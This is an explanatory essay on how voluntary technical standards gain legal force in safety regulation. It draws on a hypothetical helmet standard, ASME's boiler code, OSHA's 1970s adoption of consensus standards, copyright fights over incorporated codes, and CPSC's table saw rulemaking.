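# The role of technical standards in hard and soft safety regulation

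## What technical standards are, and what makes regulation hard or soft

A technical standard is a document, usually written by a committee, that sets requirements or test methods for a product, a process or an organisation. Standards cover the pitch of screw threads, how laboratories measure the strength of steel and the records a manufacturer keeps about complaints. Most are voluntary, so a company that ignores one breaks no law. Governments still rely on standards when they regulate dangerous things, because few regulators know every hazard in an industry as well as its engineers do, and those engineers have often already written a standard. A legislature, court, regulator or buyer can give a voluntary standard force in several ways, and the choice among them determines how far a manufacturer may depart from the standard and who has to prove what after an accident.

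Standards bodies develop and publish technical standards. The best-known international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, and ASTM International is a large American body. None of them is a government agency, though civil servants sit on many of their committees.

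World trade law distinguishes standards from regulations by whether compliance is mandatory. An annex to the agreement on technical barriers to trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, defines a "technical regulation" as a document on product characteristics, or on the related processes and production methods, with which compliance is mandatory. A "standard" can have the same content, but it comes from a recognised body and compliance is voluntary. If a committee publishes a drop test for bicycle helmets, the document is a standard. If a parliament then forbids the sale of helmets that fail the test, the act is a technical regulation, while the committee's document on its own remains a standard.

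Standards bodies can also sign up to a code of good practice under the same agreement. According to the US International Trade Administration, a body that accepts the code publishes its work programme at least every six months, builds on international standards unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate, and gives interested parties in other member countries 60 days to comment before adopting a standard.

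### How ISO and IEC agree a standard

ISO and IEC work under a common rulebook that took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). It sets out who may take part, how long each vote lasts and what counts as agreement (ISO/IEC, 2026).

The members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. A national body can join a technical committee as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observing member, which may see drafts and comment on them. A working group drafts the standard. Participating members appoint most of its experts, who act as individuals and not as representatives of their country. People from industry often write the standards that safety regulators refer to, according to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, an American study that draws on pipeline and offshore oil regulation.

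Suppose a country proposes an international standard for bicycle helmets, which we will call H 100. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve the proposal, and at least four of them must nominate experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members. A working group then writes a draft. The committee circulates it for comment, normally for eight weeks, and must respond to every comment. There may be several drafts before the chair judges that the members have reached consensus.

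ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account, with no "sustained opposition" on a matter of substance from any important group among those affected. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed. The objector can insist on a hearing and can appeal, but has no veto. Whether a committee has reached consensus therefore depends a good deal on which interests its leadership considers important.

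The draft then goes to enquiry, where every national body, whether or not it belongs to the committee, has 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Suppose 24 participating members and 16 other countries vote on H 100, and the participating members split 16 to 8, which is exactly two-thirds in favour. If two of the other countries vote no and the rest vote yes, ten of the forty votes are negative and the draft passes. If a third also votes no, the draft fails, although 29 countries voted for it. If the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, it usually puts a final draft to another six-week vote under the same thresholds, and nobody can alter the technical content at that stage.

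Members of the public have no vote in this process. They reach an ISO committee through their national body, which is responsible for considering all the relevant interests in its country. In many countries, the national body also invites public comments on the enquiry draft. ISO and IEC count travel and experts' time among the costs of developing standards, and a helmet manufacturer can bear those costs more easily than a cyclists' association can.

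The process is slow. ISO now gives a project 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and automatically cancels it if it misses the deadline. A committee that needs to publish sooner can issue a lesser document, a Publicly Available Specification, which requires only a simple majority in an eight-week vote. It lasts six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A full standard can last much longer. Under maintenance rules that start in May 2027, the committee must confirm, revise or withdraw a first edition within five years, and each confirmation can add up to 12 more years.

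### Types of standard and ways of checking

H 100 could take several forms. As a design standard, it would specify how the helmet is made, say with a polystyrene liner at least 25 millimetres thick. As a performance standard, it would leave the materials open but require that when a laboratory drops the helmet from 1.5 metres with a metal head inside, the head decelerates at no more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity. As a management-system standard, it would require the company to assess risks, train staff, keep records and investigate complaints. The WTO's code of good practice favours performance standards over design standards wherever appropriate, which leaves manufacturers free to find a better liner.

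Regulators sort their own rules in much the same way, and the National Academies give examples from pipelines. American and Canadian regulators require operators to install cathodic protection, a low electric current that stops steel from corroding. A prescriptive rule makes sense here because engineers understand corrosion well and one remedy works under a wide range of conditions. To prevent bursts, the American regulator supplies a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the steel and the wall thickness. The risk of damage from other people's digging depends on where the pipe runs, so all operators must use a "call before you dig" system, but each must also write its own prevention programme.

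None of these suits everyone. Prescriptive rules go out of date where technology changes quickly, and they can keep better methods off the market. But when the American regulator extended management requirements to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they had too few engineers to design a management system and would prefer plain instructions. A management-system certificate is also inherently limited as evidence of safety, because it shows that a company follows certain procedures but not that its helmets work.

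Conformity assessment means checking that a product or company meets the standard. In first-party assessment, the manufacturer tests its own helmet and declares that it meets H 100. In second-party assessment, the buyer checks, as when a bicycle-hire company sends an inspector to the factory. In third-party assessment, a body independent of the manufacturer and buyer tests the helmet or audits the factory, then issues a certificate. Its independence is a matter of degree, since the manufacturer often chooses and pays the certifier. The law or contract that refers to a standard normally determines which kind of assessment applies, so two countries can adopt the same drop test with very different levels of scrutiny.

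### Obligation, precision and delegation

How detailed a rule is doesn't determine how hard it is. The usual vocabulary for this distinction comes from research on treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, describes legal arrangements along three dimensions that can vary independently: obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is the degree to which it unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which third parties, such as a court or an agency, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes over it and perhaps make further rules.

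Abbott and Duncan Snidal, writing in the same year, used a shorthand for the three dimensions of obligation, precision and delegation. A capital letter stands for a high level, a small letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one. The hardest law is {O,P,D}, and law becomes softer as any of the three weakens. When H 100 is first published, it is {-,P,-}, because it specifies the height of the drop, the weight of the metal head and the maximum instrument reading, but binds nobody. A statute that requires all helmets to be "safe", with a regulator to enforce it, is {O,-,D}, because everyone must obey it but no one can be sure what it requires. Standards appeal to legislators largely because they allow the two to be combined, with the statute supplying the obligation and the committee supplying the precision.

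Precise rules can be less effective than vague ones, though. *The Concept of Legalization* gives the example of an instruction to "drive slowly", which can slow drivers more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if they normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. Exact wording can also reveal loopholes. A manufacturer who knows that the laboratory always drops the helmet on its crown can thicken the crown and save money on the sides.

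Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopted the three dimensions but conceded a point to lawyers who find the idea of soft law confused. When a judge decides a case, an instrument is either binding or not. Degrees of hardness matter earlier, when people choose what kind of instrument to make. From that perspective, hard regulation consists of legally binding rules that an authority can interpret and enforce. Soft regulation consists of standards, codes, guidance and commitments, which create expectations that nobody can directly enforce by law.

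Earlier scholars had treated hard and soft law as alternatives, each better in some circumstances, or as complements, with a non-binding text preparing the ground for a binding one or filling in its details afterwards. Shaffer and Pollack added that the two can be rivals, because states and companies that dislike a binding rule sometimes promote a softer one to undermine it. Their example was the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. They expected rivalry where powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses, and complementary use where such states agree. They also argued that a soft forum can harden once its work has consequences elsewhere in the law, because the participants bargain more strategically and persuade each other less. The same could happen in a standards committee. A manufacturer may accept a strict test while H 100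 is only advice, but has reason to contest every number if a statute is going to refer to it.

Shaffer and Pollack also take from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala a distinction between compliance, which means that behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. If every helmet on sale had already passed the drop test before the committee wrote it into H 100, compliance would be perfect, but the standard would have made no one safer.

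### How a voluntary helmet standard gains force

Suppose the committee published H 100 in 2020 and a second edition, with a stricter test, in 2026. The table lists seven ways the standard could have gained force in a country. Laws vary in their wording, so the entries describe the usual arrangement.

| Route | What it looks like | Who may depart from H 100 | Who must prove what | When the 2026 edition appears |
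|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated reference | A regulation requires helmets to meet "H 100:2020" | Nobody, unless the regulator grants an exemption | The regulator proves that a helmet fails the 2020 test | Nothing changes until the regulator amends the regulation |
| Undated reference | A regulation requires helmets to meet "the latest edition of H 100" | Nobody, unless the regulator grants an exemption | The regulator proves that a helmet fails the current test | The new test becomes law without any act of government |
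| Official list with a presumption | A statute requires "adequate protection", and an authority lists H 100:2020 | Any manufacturer | If the maker followed H 100, the authority must show that the helmet is inadequate; if not, the maker must show that it is adequate | The 2020 edition keeps its effect until the authority changes the list |
| Accepted means of compliance | The regulator announces that H 100:2020 is one way to satisfy its rule | Any manufacturer whose alternative satisfies the regulator | The maker shows that it followed H 100, or that its alternative meets the rule | The regulator decides whether to accept the new edition |
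| Safe harbour | A statute shields makers who follow H 100 from certain penalties or claims | Anyone, at the price of the shield | The maker proves that it followed H 100 | The statute decides, often with a period of grace for changing over |
| Purchasing condition | A city buys only helmets with a certificate to H 100:2020 | Any maker prepared to lose the sale | The seller produces the certificate | The contract stays with the 2020 edition, and the next tender can name the new one |
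| Evidence in a negligence suit | An injured rider sues the maker and cites H 100 | Anyone, at some risk in court | The rider proves that the maker took too little care and so caused the injury | The court looks mainly at what was reasonable when the maker sold the helmet |

Dated and undated references both make H 100 part of a binding rule by citing it instead of copying it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. They differ in who controls later changes to the law. With a dated reference, public officials approve every change, but the law can fall behind the standard. In 2030 a manufacturer might still have to build to the 2020 test, and if that edition conflicts with a newer, better one, a helmet that meets only the newer one is illegal. With an undated reference, the law follows each new edition automatically. But a private committee then changes the legal duties of people who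 had no part in its vote, and can do so even if a quarter of the voting countries object. US federal agencies avoid that problem by incorporating only a specific edition.

Under both the official list and the accepted means of compliance, a manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard. The official list creates a statutory presumption, the method used in European product law. This binds the authorities, so an inspector who doubts the safety of a helmet that meets the listed standard has to show what is wrong with it. An accepted means of compliance is the regulator's own statement, which the regulator can usually withdraw. In practice, both encourage manufacturers to follow the standard. A company that follows H 100 pays a laboratory for a known test, while one that departs from it has to produce new evidence and arguments that its helmet is safe, which small companies seldom do.

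A 2016 American rule on offshore drilling is an example of this permissive kind of reference. The rule, which the National Academies describe, requires operators to centre the steel casing in a well adequately so that cement fills the space around it. Operators may use the bow-shaped centralisers that industry standards recommend, or anything else that achieves the same result. The regulator wrote the rule this way because new devices were appearing.

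A safe harbour encourages manufacturers to follow a standard by offering them legal protection if they do. A manufacturer that ignores H 100 commits no offence by doing so, but it faces the ordinary law without that protection. How much the public gains depends on how demanding the standard is, because an easy one protects manufacturers while requiring little of them.

The last two routes need no legislator. A large enough buyer can make a voluntary standard compulsory for anyone who wants to stay in business by requiring it of suppliers. In a negligence suit, whether a manufacturer met H 100 can weigh heavily, but failing to meet it usually does not settle the case, and meeting it does not always clear the manufacturer, since a whole industry can be careless at once. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, pointed out in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best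 Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that courts may hold companies liable for harm caused by ignoring well-established industry principles, and that companies have a strong reason to follow such principles if insurers will not otherwise cover their liability.

### The case for soft regulation and the case against it

Marchant defended soft law for artificial intelligence mainly on the grounds of speed. The "pacing problem" arises when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through legislation. He recalled that some participants in discussions about nanotechnology 15 years earlier had insisted that only hard law would do, yet the United States still had no nanotechnology-specific law when he wrote. Guidelines and private standards are easier to try out and to abandon, and they can cross borders. Marchant and Brad Allenby had already made a similar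 case about international agreements in *Soft law*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that treaties take too much effort to be effective for most technologies, and that governments were exploring private standards, codes of conduct, guidelines and forums for dialogue instead.

This argument needs qualifying for formal technical standards. A standard that takes the full 36 months ISO allows, or 48 with the extension, is no quicker to develop than many statutes are to pass. A company can publish a code of conduct in a week, but only because hardly anyone else has to agree to it, and the code therefore lacks some of the legitimacy that Marchant thinks soft law needs to work.

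The main argument against soft regulation is that those who most need restraint can ignore it. According to Shaffer and Pollack, realist and rationalist scholars of international relations tend to discount soft law because states can more easily disregard it when it conflicts with their interests. They cite Richard Steinberg, who wrote that most realists, positivists and public international lawyers consider soft law inconsequential, and Andrew Guzman, who called it a weaker form of commitment. The lawyer Jan Klabbers made a different objection, that administrators can use soft instruments to conceal their exercise of power at the expense of citizens.

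Marchant's own research gives the critics some support. He reported for the Carnegie Council that he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez had collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI, and that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. The more effective programmes had credible indirect enforcement and were seen as legitimate. In stem cell research, for example, the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they follow agreed research standards. Marchant expected AI to be harder. Companies readily follow a guideline that makes their products compatible with others or improves their reputation, but he saw much less reason for them to follow one that cuts their profits, such as a rule against deploying ways to manipulate people.

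## Steam boilers and workplaces: private codes that became American law

A steam boiler heats water under pressure in a closed metal shell. If the shell tears, much of the water flashes into steam at once, with enough force to level a building. Nineteenth-century factory owners raised the pressure in their boilers to get more power. A typical setting rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, the society's first decade. The federal government was reluctant to make rules for industry, so standardisation fell to private groups.

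Insurers were among the first to act. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, used its own inspectors to examine the boilers it covered and published a running list of explosions in its magazine. In the first years of the twentieth century, the list showed roughly 400 explosions and 300 deaths a year in the United States.

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to the New England Historical Society, the operators had shut down their newer boiler for maintenance after a hard winter and were using an older one. The older boiler tore through the four-storey building. The floors collapsed onto each other and burned with survivors trapped under timber and machinery, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). ASME puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured.

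Investigators blamed a hidden crack in a lap seam, a joint where the edges of two plates overlap and are riveted together. A shell with a lap seam is not perfectly round, so the plate flexes at the overlap whenever the pressure rises. A crack can grow there for years, out of an inspector's sight.

### From a state rulebook to a national code

In 1907 the Massachusetts legislature created a Board of Boiler Rules. The state's chief boiler inspector chaired it, and the other members represented boiler users, manufacturers, insurers and the engineers who operated boilers. Ohio introduced similar rules in 1911. Other states and cities had different rules or none, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in another.

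ASME appointed a committee in 1911 to write a code that any state could use. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was a single book of 114 pages. Much of it was a design standard. For boiler shells more than 36 inches across, it ruled out lap seams along the length of the shell and required butt joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge and riveted straps cover the join on both sides. It also supplied a formula for the highest pressure at which an owner could run a boiler:

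P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

TS is the tensile strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the seam as a fraction of that of solid plate, R is the inside radius of the shell, and FS is a factor of safety, which the committee set at five for new boilers. For a shell with a radius of 36 inches, made of half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch and a seam 80% as strong as the plate, the formula allows a pressure of 122 pounds per square inch, a fifth of the pressure at which the shell should burst.

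The code was not binding until a state adopted it. Manufacturers wanted one set of rules for the whole country, so they formed a society to lobby legislatures to adopt the code. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, so that a boiler approved in one place would be accepted in another. By 1982, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the code.

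In a typical state, the legislature passes a short boiler law that authorizes a board or the labour department to make detailed rules. That body incorporates the ASME code by reference, usually naming an edition. Before a manufacturer can put the ASME mark on a boiler, it must document its quality controls, pass a review at its factory and sign a contract with an inspection agency, often an insurance company. The agency's inspector, who holds a National Board commission, checks the design papers, watches the manufacturer fill the boiler with water and raise the pressure above the working level, and signs a data report. The manufacturer then stamps the boiler and normally registers it with the National Board.

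After installation, the state issues an operating certificate and requires regular inspections. Many states accept an insurer's inspection in place of their own. This saves public money and assigns the inspection to a company that will have to pay if the boiler explodes. An owner whose boiler fails an inspection can lose both the insurance on it and the right to run it.

Committees of volunteer engineers revise the code. Most of these engineers work for manufacturers, users, insurers and public authorities. ASME now issues a new edition every two years. Between editions, the committees can publish a "code case", which permits a new material or method that the printed text does not yet cover. They also answer written questions about what the text means. States adopt new editions at different speeds, so the edition in force can vary by state.

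### How much safety the code produced

The National Board recorded 127 deaths from 1992 to 2001, or about 13 a year, compared with roughly 300 a year at the start of the twentieth century, when the population was little more than a quarter as large. The two series do not match exactly, because the later one covers other pressure vessels as well as boilers and includes many minor accidents, while the insurer's list relied partly on newspaper reports. Neither difference comes close to explaining a fall of that size.

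The code's share of the fall is much harder to determine. Electric motors replaced steam engines on factory floors, so fewer people worked beside a large boiler. Steel improved, welding replaced riveting and X-rays let inspectors look inside a joint. The code committee relied on these advances when it cut the factor of safety from five to four around the middle of the century and to 3.5 in 1999. Insurers had also been inspecting boilers for almost fifty years before the code existed.

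The strongest evidence in the code's favour is that it banned from large new boilers the kind of seam that had failed in Brockton. It also gave state and insurance inspectors everywhere the same rules to apply. However, the National Board attributed more than four-fifths of the accidents in its ten-year count to human error or ignorance, such as poor maintenance, which a construction code does little to prevent. The most defensible conclusion is that the code helped as part of a system in which inspectors examined every boiler both before it left the factory and while it was in use. No one can separate the effect of the code's rules from that of the inspections using the surviving figures.

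### OSHA adopts 4,400 standards in a month

Congress tried a much faster version of the same method for workplaces in general. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 led to a new federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and gave it two years to adopt existing federal rules and private consensus standards without the usual public rulemaking. Within a month of its creation, OSHA had adopted about 4,400 standards, according to Nichols and Zeckhauser's assessment six years later, *Government comes to the workplace*. Many came from voluntary codes published by organisations such as the American National Standards Institute.

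Business had asked for this because employers feared that an agency with only a general duty to enforce would act arbitrarily, and they wanted the certainty of written rules. But Levin, a former Labor Department lawyer, pointed out in *The Limits of OSHA Reform* (1979) that the private committees had never meant their guidelines to be binding, and that some of them reflected manufacturers' specifications, parochial interests or outdated public health rules. Nichols and Zeckhauser added that safety experts had dominated the committees and few members knew much about production or costs. This did no harm as long as companies could ignore the guidelines.

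Employers read the standards closely once OSHA could fine people for breaking them. One required toilet seats to be split at the front. Another banned ice in drinking water, a rule from the time when suppliers cut ice from polluted rivers and lakes. More than 140 covered portable wooden ladders, including a limit on the number of knotholes.

OSHA had adopted the standards quickly because Congress had waived the normal procedure, but the waiver did not cover corrections. OSHA eventually deleted about 1,000 provisions, including the one on toilet seats, under an administrator who took office in 1977. New standards took even longer. An industry association asked for a rule on coke oven emissions in 1971, and OSHA issued it in October 1976, after input from a research institute, an advisory committee and the public.

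The dated references caused a longer-lasting problem. Nichols and Zeckhauser found that OSHA was already failing to keep up with the private bodies' revisions, and decades later its rule on flammable liquids still cited the 1968 edition of ASME's code for pressure vessels. OSHA does not penalise employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well, but it does not require anyone to follow the newer edition.

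The early evidence on injuries was discouraging. In manufacturing, the rate of injuries that caused lost workdays rose by an average of 2.3% a year from 1972 to 1975, about the same as in the 1960s. The rate of less serious injuries fell by almost 17% over the three years. The best result Nichols and Zeckhauser could find came from a study of California, which estimated that OSHA had cut manufacturing injuries by 2 to 3% in 1974. They doubted even that figure, because the calculation left out types of "preventable" accident that had risen more than expected.

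Poor standards were only part of the reason. In 1976 OSHA's inspectors made 76,671 visits, to fewer than 2% of the country's workplaces, and the average fine was $37.49 per violation. Barely a fifth of the firms they visited were complying. Most of the standards also dealt with the physical condition of buildings and machines. Californian safety engineers who reviewed injury reports judged that a fully effective inspection programme could have prevented only 18% of the accidents. Boiler inspectors had a much easier task, because boilers fail in a few well-understood ways and the state knew where each boiler was.

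### The federal preference for private standards

Despite OSHA's experience, Congress continued to support the use of private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must explain its reasons to the White House Office of Management and Budget.

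That office's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, defines a voluntary consensus body by its procedures, which must include openness, a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal and consensus. The agency still decides whether a standard is good enough for its purpose and may reject it. Because OSHA had exposed the problem of outdated citations, the circular also asks agencies to check periodically whether the editions they cite are still current.

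More than 23,000 sections of federal regulations now incorporate standards by reference, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), a copyright bill. State and local building, fire and electrical codes add many more such sections.

### ASME v. Hydrolevel: who interprets the code

When a private body's code is law, the body's interpretation of it can decide whether a product sells. Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell too low. Its version included a time delay so that a brief movement of the water would not trip it. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market.

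A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the boiler code. The subcommittee's chairman worked for the Hartford insurance company. The two men and other McDonnell & Miller executives discussed how to word a question to ASME about whether the code allowed a time delay. The company sent the question to ASME, where an official passed it to the chairman. He drafted a reply suggesting that a device with a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the letter to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

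Hydrolevel found out the following year and complained. ASME sent a correction confirming that the code did not prohibit such devices, but Hydrolevel kept losing business and sued under antitrust law. McDonnell & Miller's parent company and the insurer settled. ASME went to trial and lost, and the jury set damages at $3.3 million, which antitrust law triples.

ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In 1982 the Supreme Court still held it liable, by six votes to three, because the two men had acted with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders had good reason to think they spoke for ASME. The majority reasoned that a body with so much influence over the market was best placed to prevent abuse by its volunteers, and that liability would give it a reason to. The dissenters objected to imposing triple damages on a non-profit society for its volunteers' private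 wrongdoing.

ASME's consensus procedures had not protected Hydrolevel. They governed how the committee wrote the code, but two people with an interest in the answer could shape a letter about what the code meant. In practice, states that had adopted the code had also adopted ASME's explanations of it.

### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies usually own the copyright in their standards and sell copies, so an electrician might have to pay a private organisation to find out what the law requires. A 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service traces more than four decades of litigation over whether that is acceptable.

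Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two Texas towns on a non-commercial website. The towns had adopted a private model code, and its publisher objected. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled for Veeck, with six judges dissenting. It held that the model code entered the public domain when it became law. In the 1990s, two other federal appeals courts had upheld the copyrights in a guide to used-car prices and a list of medical procedure codes. One of them worried that ending a copyright because a state had cited the work might amount to taking private property without compensation.

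Later courts mostly avoided that question and turned to fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In the main case, ASTM and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had posted thousands of standards online, in 2013. A trial court eventually found fair use for 184 of the 217 disputed standards, including all those the law had incorporated word for word. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that non-commercial posting of standards, as incorporated into law, is fair use. It accepted that free copies would probably reduce demand, but found the evidence of actual losses inconclusive.

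In April 2026 the appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, extended that reasoning to a business. UpCodes, a start-up, lets anyone with a free account read standards that are part of the law and charges for extras such as annotation and AI tools. The court refused ASTM's request for an order to stop UpCodes from posting ten standards that Philadelphia's building law had incorporated through a model code. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the judges considered UpCodes's purpose different from ASTM's because UpCodes was telling the public what the law was. UpCodes also had to copy the standards in full, since builders have to comply with every part.

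The law's references lagged behind ASTM's updates, which weakened ASTM's case. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, while UpCodes displayed only the older editions that the law still cited. The judges were therefore unsure whether the free copies had reduced ASTM's sales of the current ones.

This was a preliminary ruling on who was likely to win at trial, and more evidence could change the result. Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), two lawyers sympathetic to the standards bodies, stress in *IBR and Fair Use* that nobody has yet established how much of ASTM's income comes from standards cited in law, or how many subscribers have cancelled because of UpCodes.

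Standards bodies reply that sales pay for organising committees, running votes and publishing revisions, which taxpayers currently do not fund. If that income disappears, they argue, standards will go out of date or governments will have to write their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answers that the people who write the codes are mostly volunteers and government employees, who "neither need nor want a copyright incentive" (EFF, 2026). That is a fair point about the writers, but it does not explain who would pay for the administration. The Congressional Research Service describes one possible compromise, in which a government that incorporates a standard would pay its publisher a fixed royalty.

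Congress is considering a different compromise. Under the Pro Codes Act, a standard would keep its copyright after being incorporated into law if its publisher put the incorporated parts online, free to read and searchable, within a reasonable time. The publisher could require readers to open an account and would not have to let them print or download anything. Anyone who claimed a publisher had broken these conditions would have to prove it.

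An earlier version of the Pro Codes Act failed in the House in July 2024, when it fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026) reported that four senators from both parties introduced the current Senate bill on 19 March 2026. At a House hearing the following month, Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argued that only Congress could resolve the uncertainty the courts had created.

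Standards bodies are divided over the bill. The National Fire Protection Association, which already lets people read its codes online for free, supports it. ASME, the American Welding Society and SAE International, which writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, oppose it. These three sell standards to fund their work, and they object that they would lose copyright unless they gave free access. ASME's general counsel testified that the bill would harm its copyright "materially—perhaps existentially", according to ASME's *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026). EFF also opposes the bill, because it would allow private control over the text of the law to continue.

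Even if the bill passed, it might not settle much, because it does not mention fair use. It would override *Veeck*, but UpCodes could concede that ASTM's copyright was valid and still win on fair use. Gesmer and Updegrove support the bill and want Congress to close that gap, though they acknowledge that this might raise constitutional questions. At the end of August 2026, the tracking service PolicyRisk still listed the Senate bill as introduced. The official record on GovInfo shows no formal step on the House version since its referral to the Judiciary Committee in June 2025.

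## American consumer products: when the regulator must defer to voluntary standards

Congress told OSHA to turn private standards into law almost at once, but it requires the regulator of most consumer products to defer to voluntary standards that work. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which can set safety standards for household goods and ban the most dangerous ones. A 1981 amendment, now in the U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards*, requires the Commission to rely on a voluntary standard instead of making a rule if complying with it would "eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk and companies are likely to comply substantially.

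Under the same amendment, the Commission's rules may set performance requirements or mandate warnings and instructions, but they can no longer specify materials or construction. For the imaginary helmet standard H 100, the Commission could prescribe the drop test but not the thickness of the liner.

### How the deference test works

The Commission can make a rule if either condition fails. Suppose nearly every manufacturer follows H 100, but riders keep suffering brain injuries from blows to the side of the head, which the drop test does not cover. The standard then does not adequately reduce the risk. Or suppose H 100 would adequately reduce the risk, but importers with a third of the market ignore it. Compliance is then arguably not substantial. The Act puts no figure on "adequately" or "substantial", so the Commission has to make a judgement in each case and defend it.

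The burden of proof is on the Commission rather than on manufacturers. Once an industry has adopted a voluntary standard and put it into practice, the Commission cannot issue a rule without publishing a finding that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk enough, or that companies are unlikely to comply. The U.S. Code also requires the Commission to find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. A company can challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which checks whether substantial evidence supports these findings. This test is fairly easy to meet for any one finding, but a challenger may need to defeat only one to overturn the rule.

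The procedure gives an industry committee several chances to prevent a rule. The Commission can begin with an advance notice that describes the hazard and invites anyone to submit an existing standard or a plan to write or improve one. If the resulting standard passes both parts of the test, the Commission must end the rulemaking. Since 1990, the Commission has been able to rely on a standard only after the standards body has given it final approval, although the standard can take effect later. The Commission must also let the public comment before it relies on a standard, and must monitor whether companies comply.

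A committee that has put off a difficult change for years therefore has a reason to make it once the Commission publishes a notice, but not to go much further than it thinks the Commission will demand.

Congress once wrote such a threat into law. Automatic garage doors could trap and crush children, so in 1990 Congress made the existing standard from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private safety-testing organisation, compulsory for new door openers. It also gave UL until 1 June 1992 to require an additional safety device. If UL missed the deadline, the Commission had to start writing its own requirement and finish by the end of October. Openers made since 1993 have had the extra protection, usually a light beam across the doorway that reverses the door when something blocks it.

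### Table saws: a proven device and a failed vote

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes the wood into it. In April 2003 Stephen Gass and his colleagues at SawStop, a small company, asked the Commission to require table saws to have a device that limits injuries when a hand touches the blade. SawStop had developed such a device and has sold saws with it since 2004. These saws put a small electrical signal on the blade, and a person's body changes the signal when it touches the blade. A brake then stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table.

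The industry preferred better guards. From January 2010 UL's voluntary standard required new saws to have a riving knife and a modular guard, which the operator can remove and replace in sections. A riving knife is a curved plate behind the blade that stops the cut wood from closing on the blade and kicking back. The Commission began a rulemaking in October 2011, more than eight years after the petition. In 2015 and 2016 UL held votes on adding a requirement for blade-contact protection to its standards. The Commission's staff supported both proposals, but both failed.

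The Commission then proposed its own rule in May 2017 and revised it in November 2023. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a tester would move an artificial finger towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the blade could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. UL's research had found that cuts of up to 4 millimetres usually heal without complex surgery. CPSC staff set the limit half a millimetre lower because the artificial finger has no outer layer of skin. In their tests, a SawStop saw cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres deep, and a rival model from Bosch between 1.8 and 2.5.

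The adequacy of the existing voluntary standard depended on how injuries had changed since 2010. Hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade-contact injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. Neither the number of injuries nor the rate per 10,000 saws in use showed a statistically significant trend over that period. In 2017 there were about 2,800 amputations.

The Commission plausibly attributed the lack of progress to people taking the new guards off, just as they had the old ones. Some cuts are impossible with a guard in place, and guards can block the operator's view. In a special study of injuries in 2017, the guard was not in use in 22 of 25 cases involving saws with modular guards and in 91 of 102 involving saws with traditional ones.

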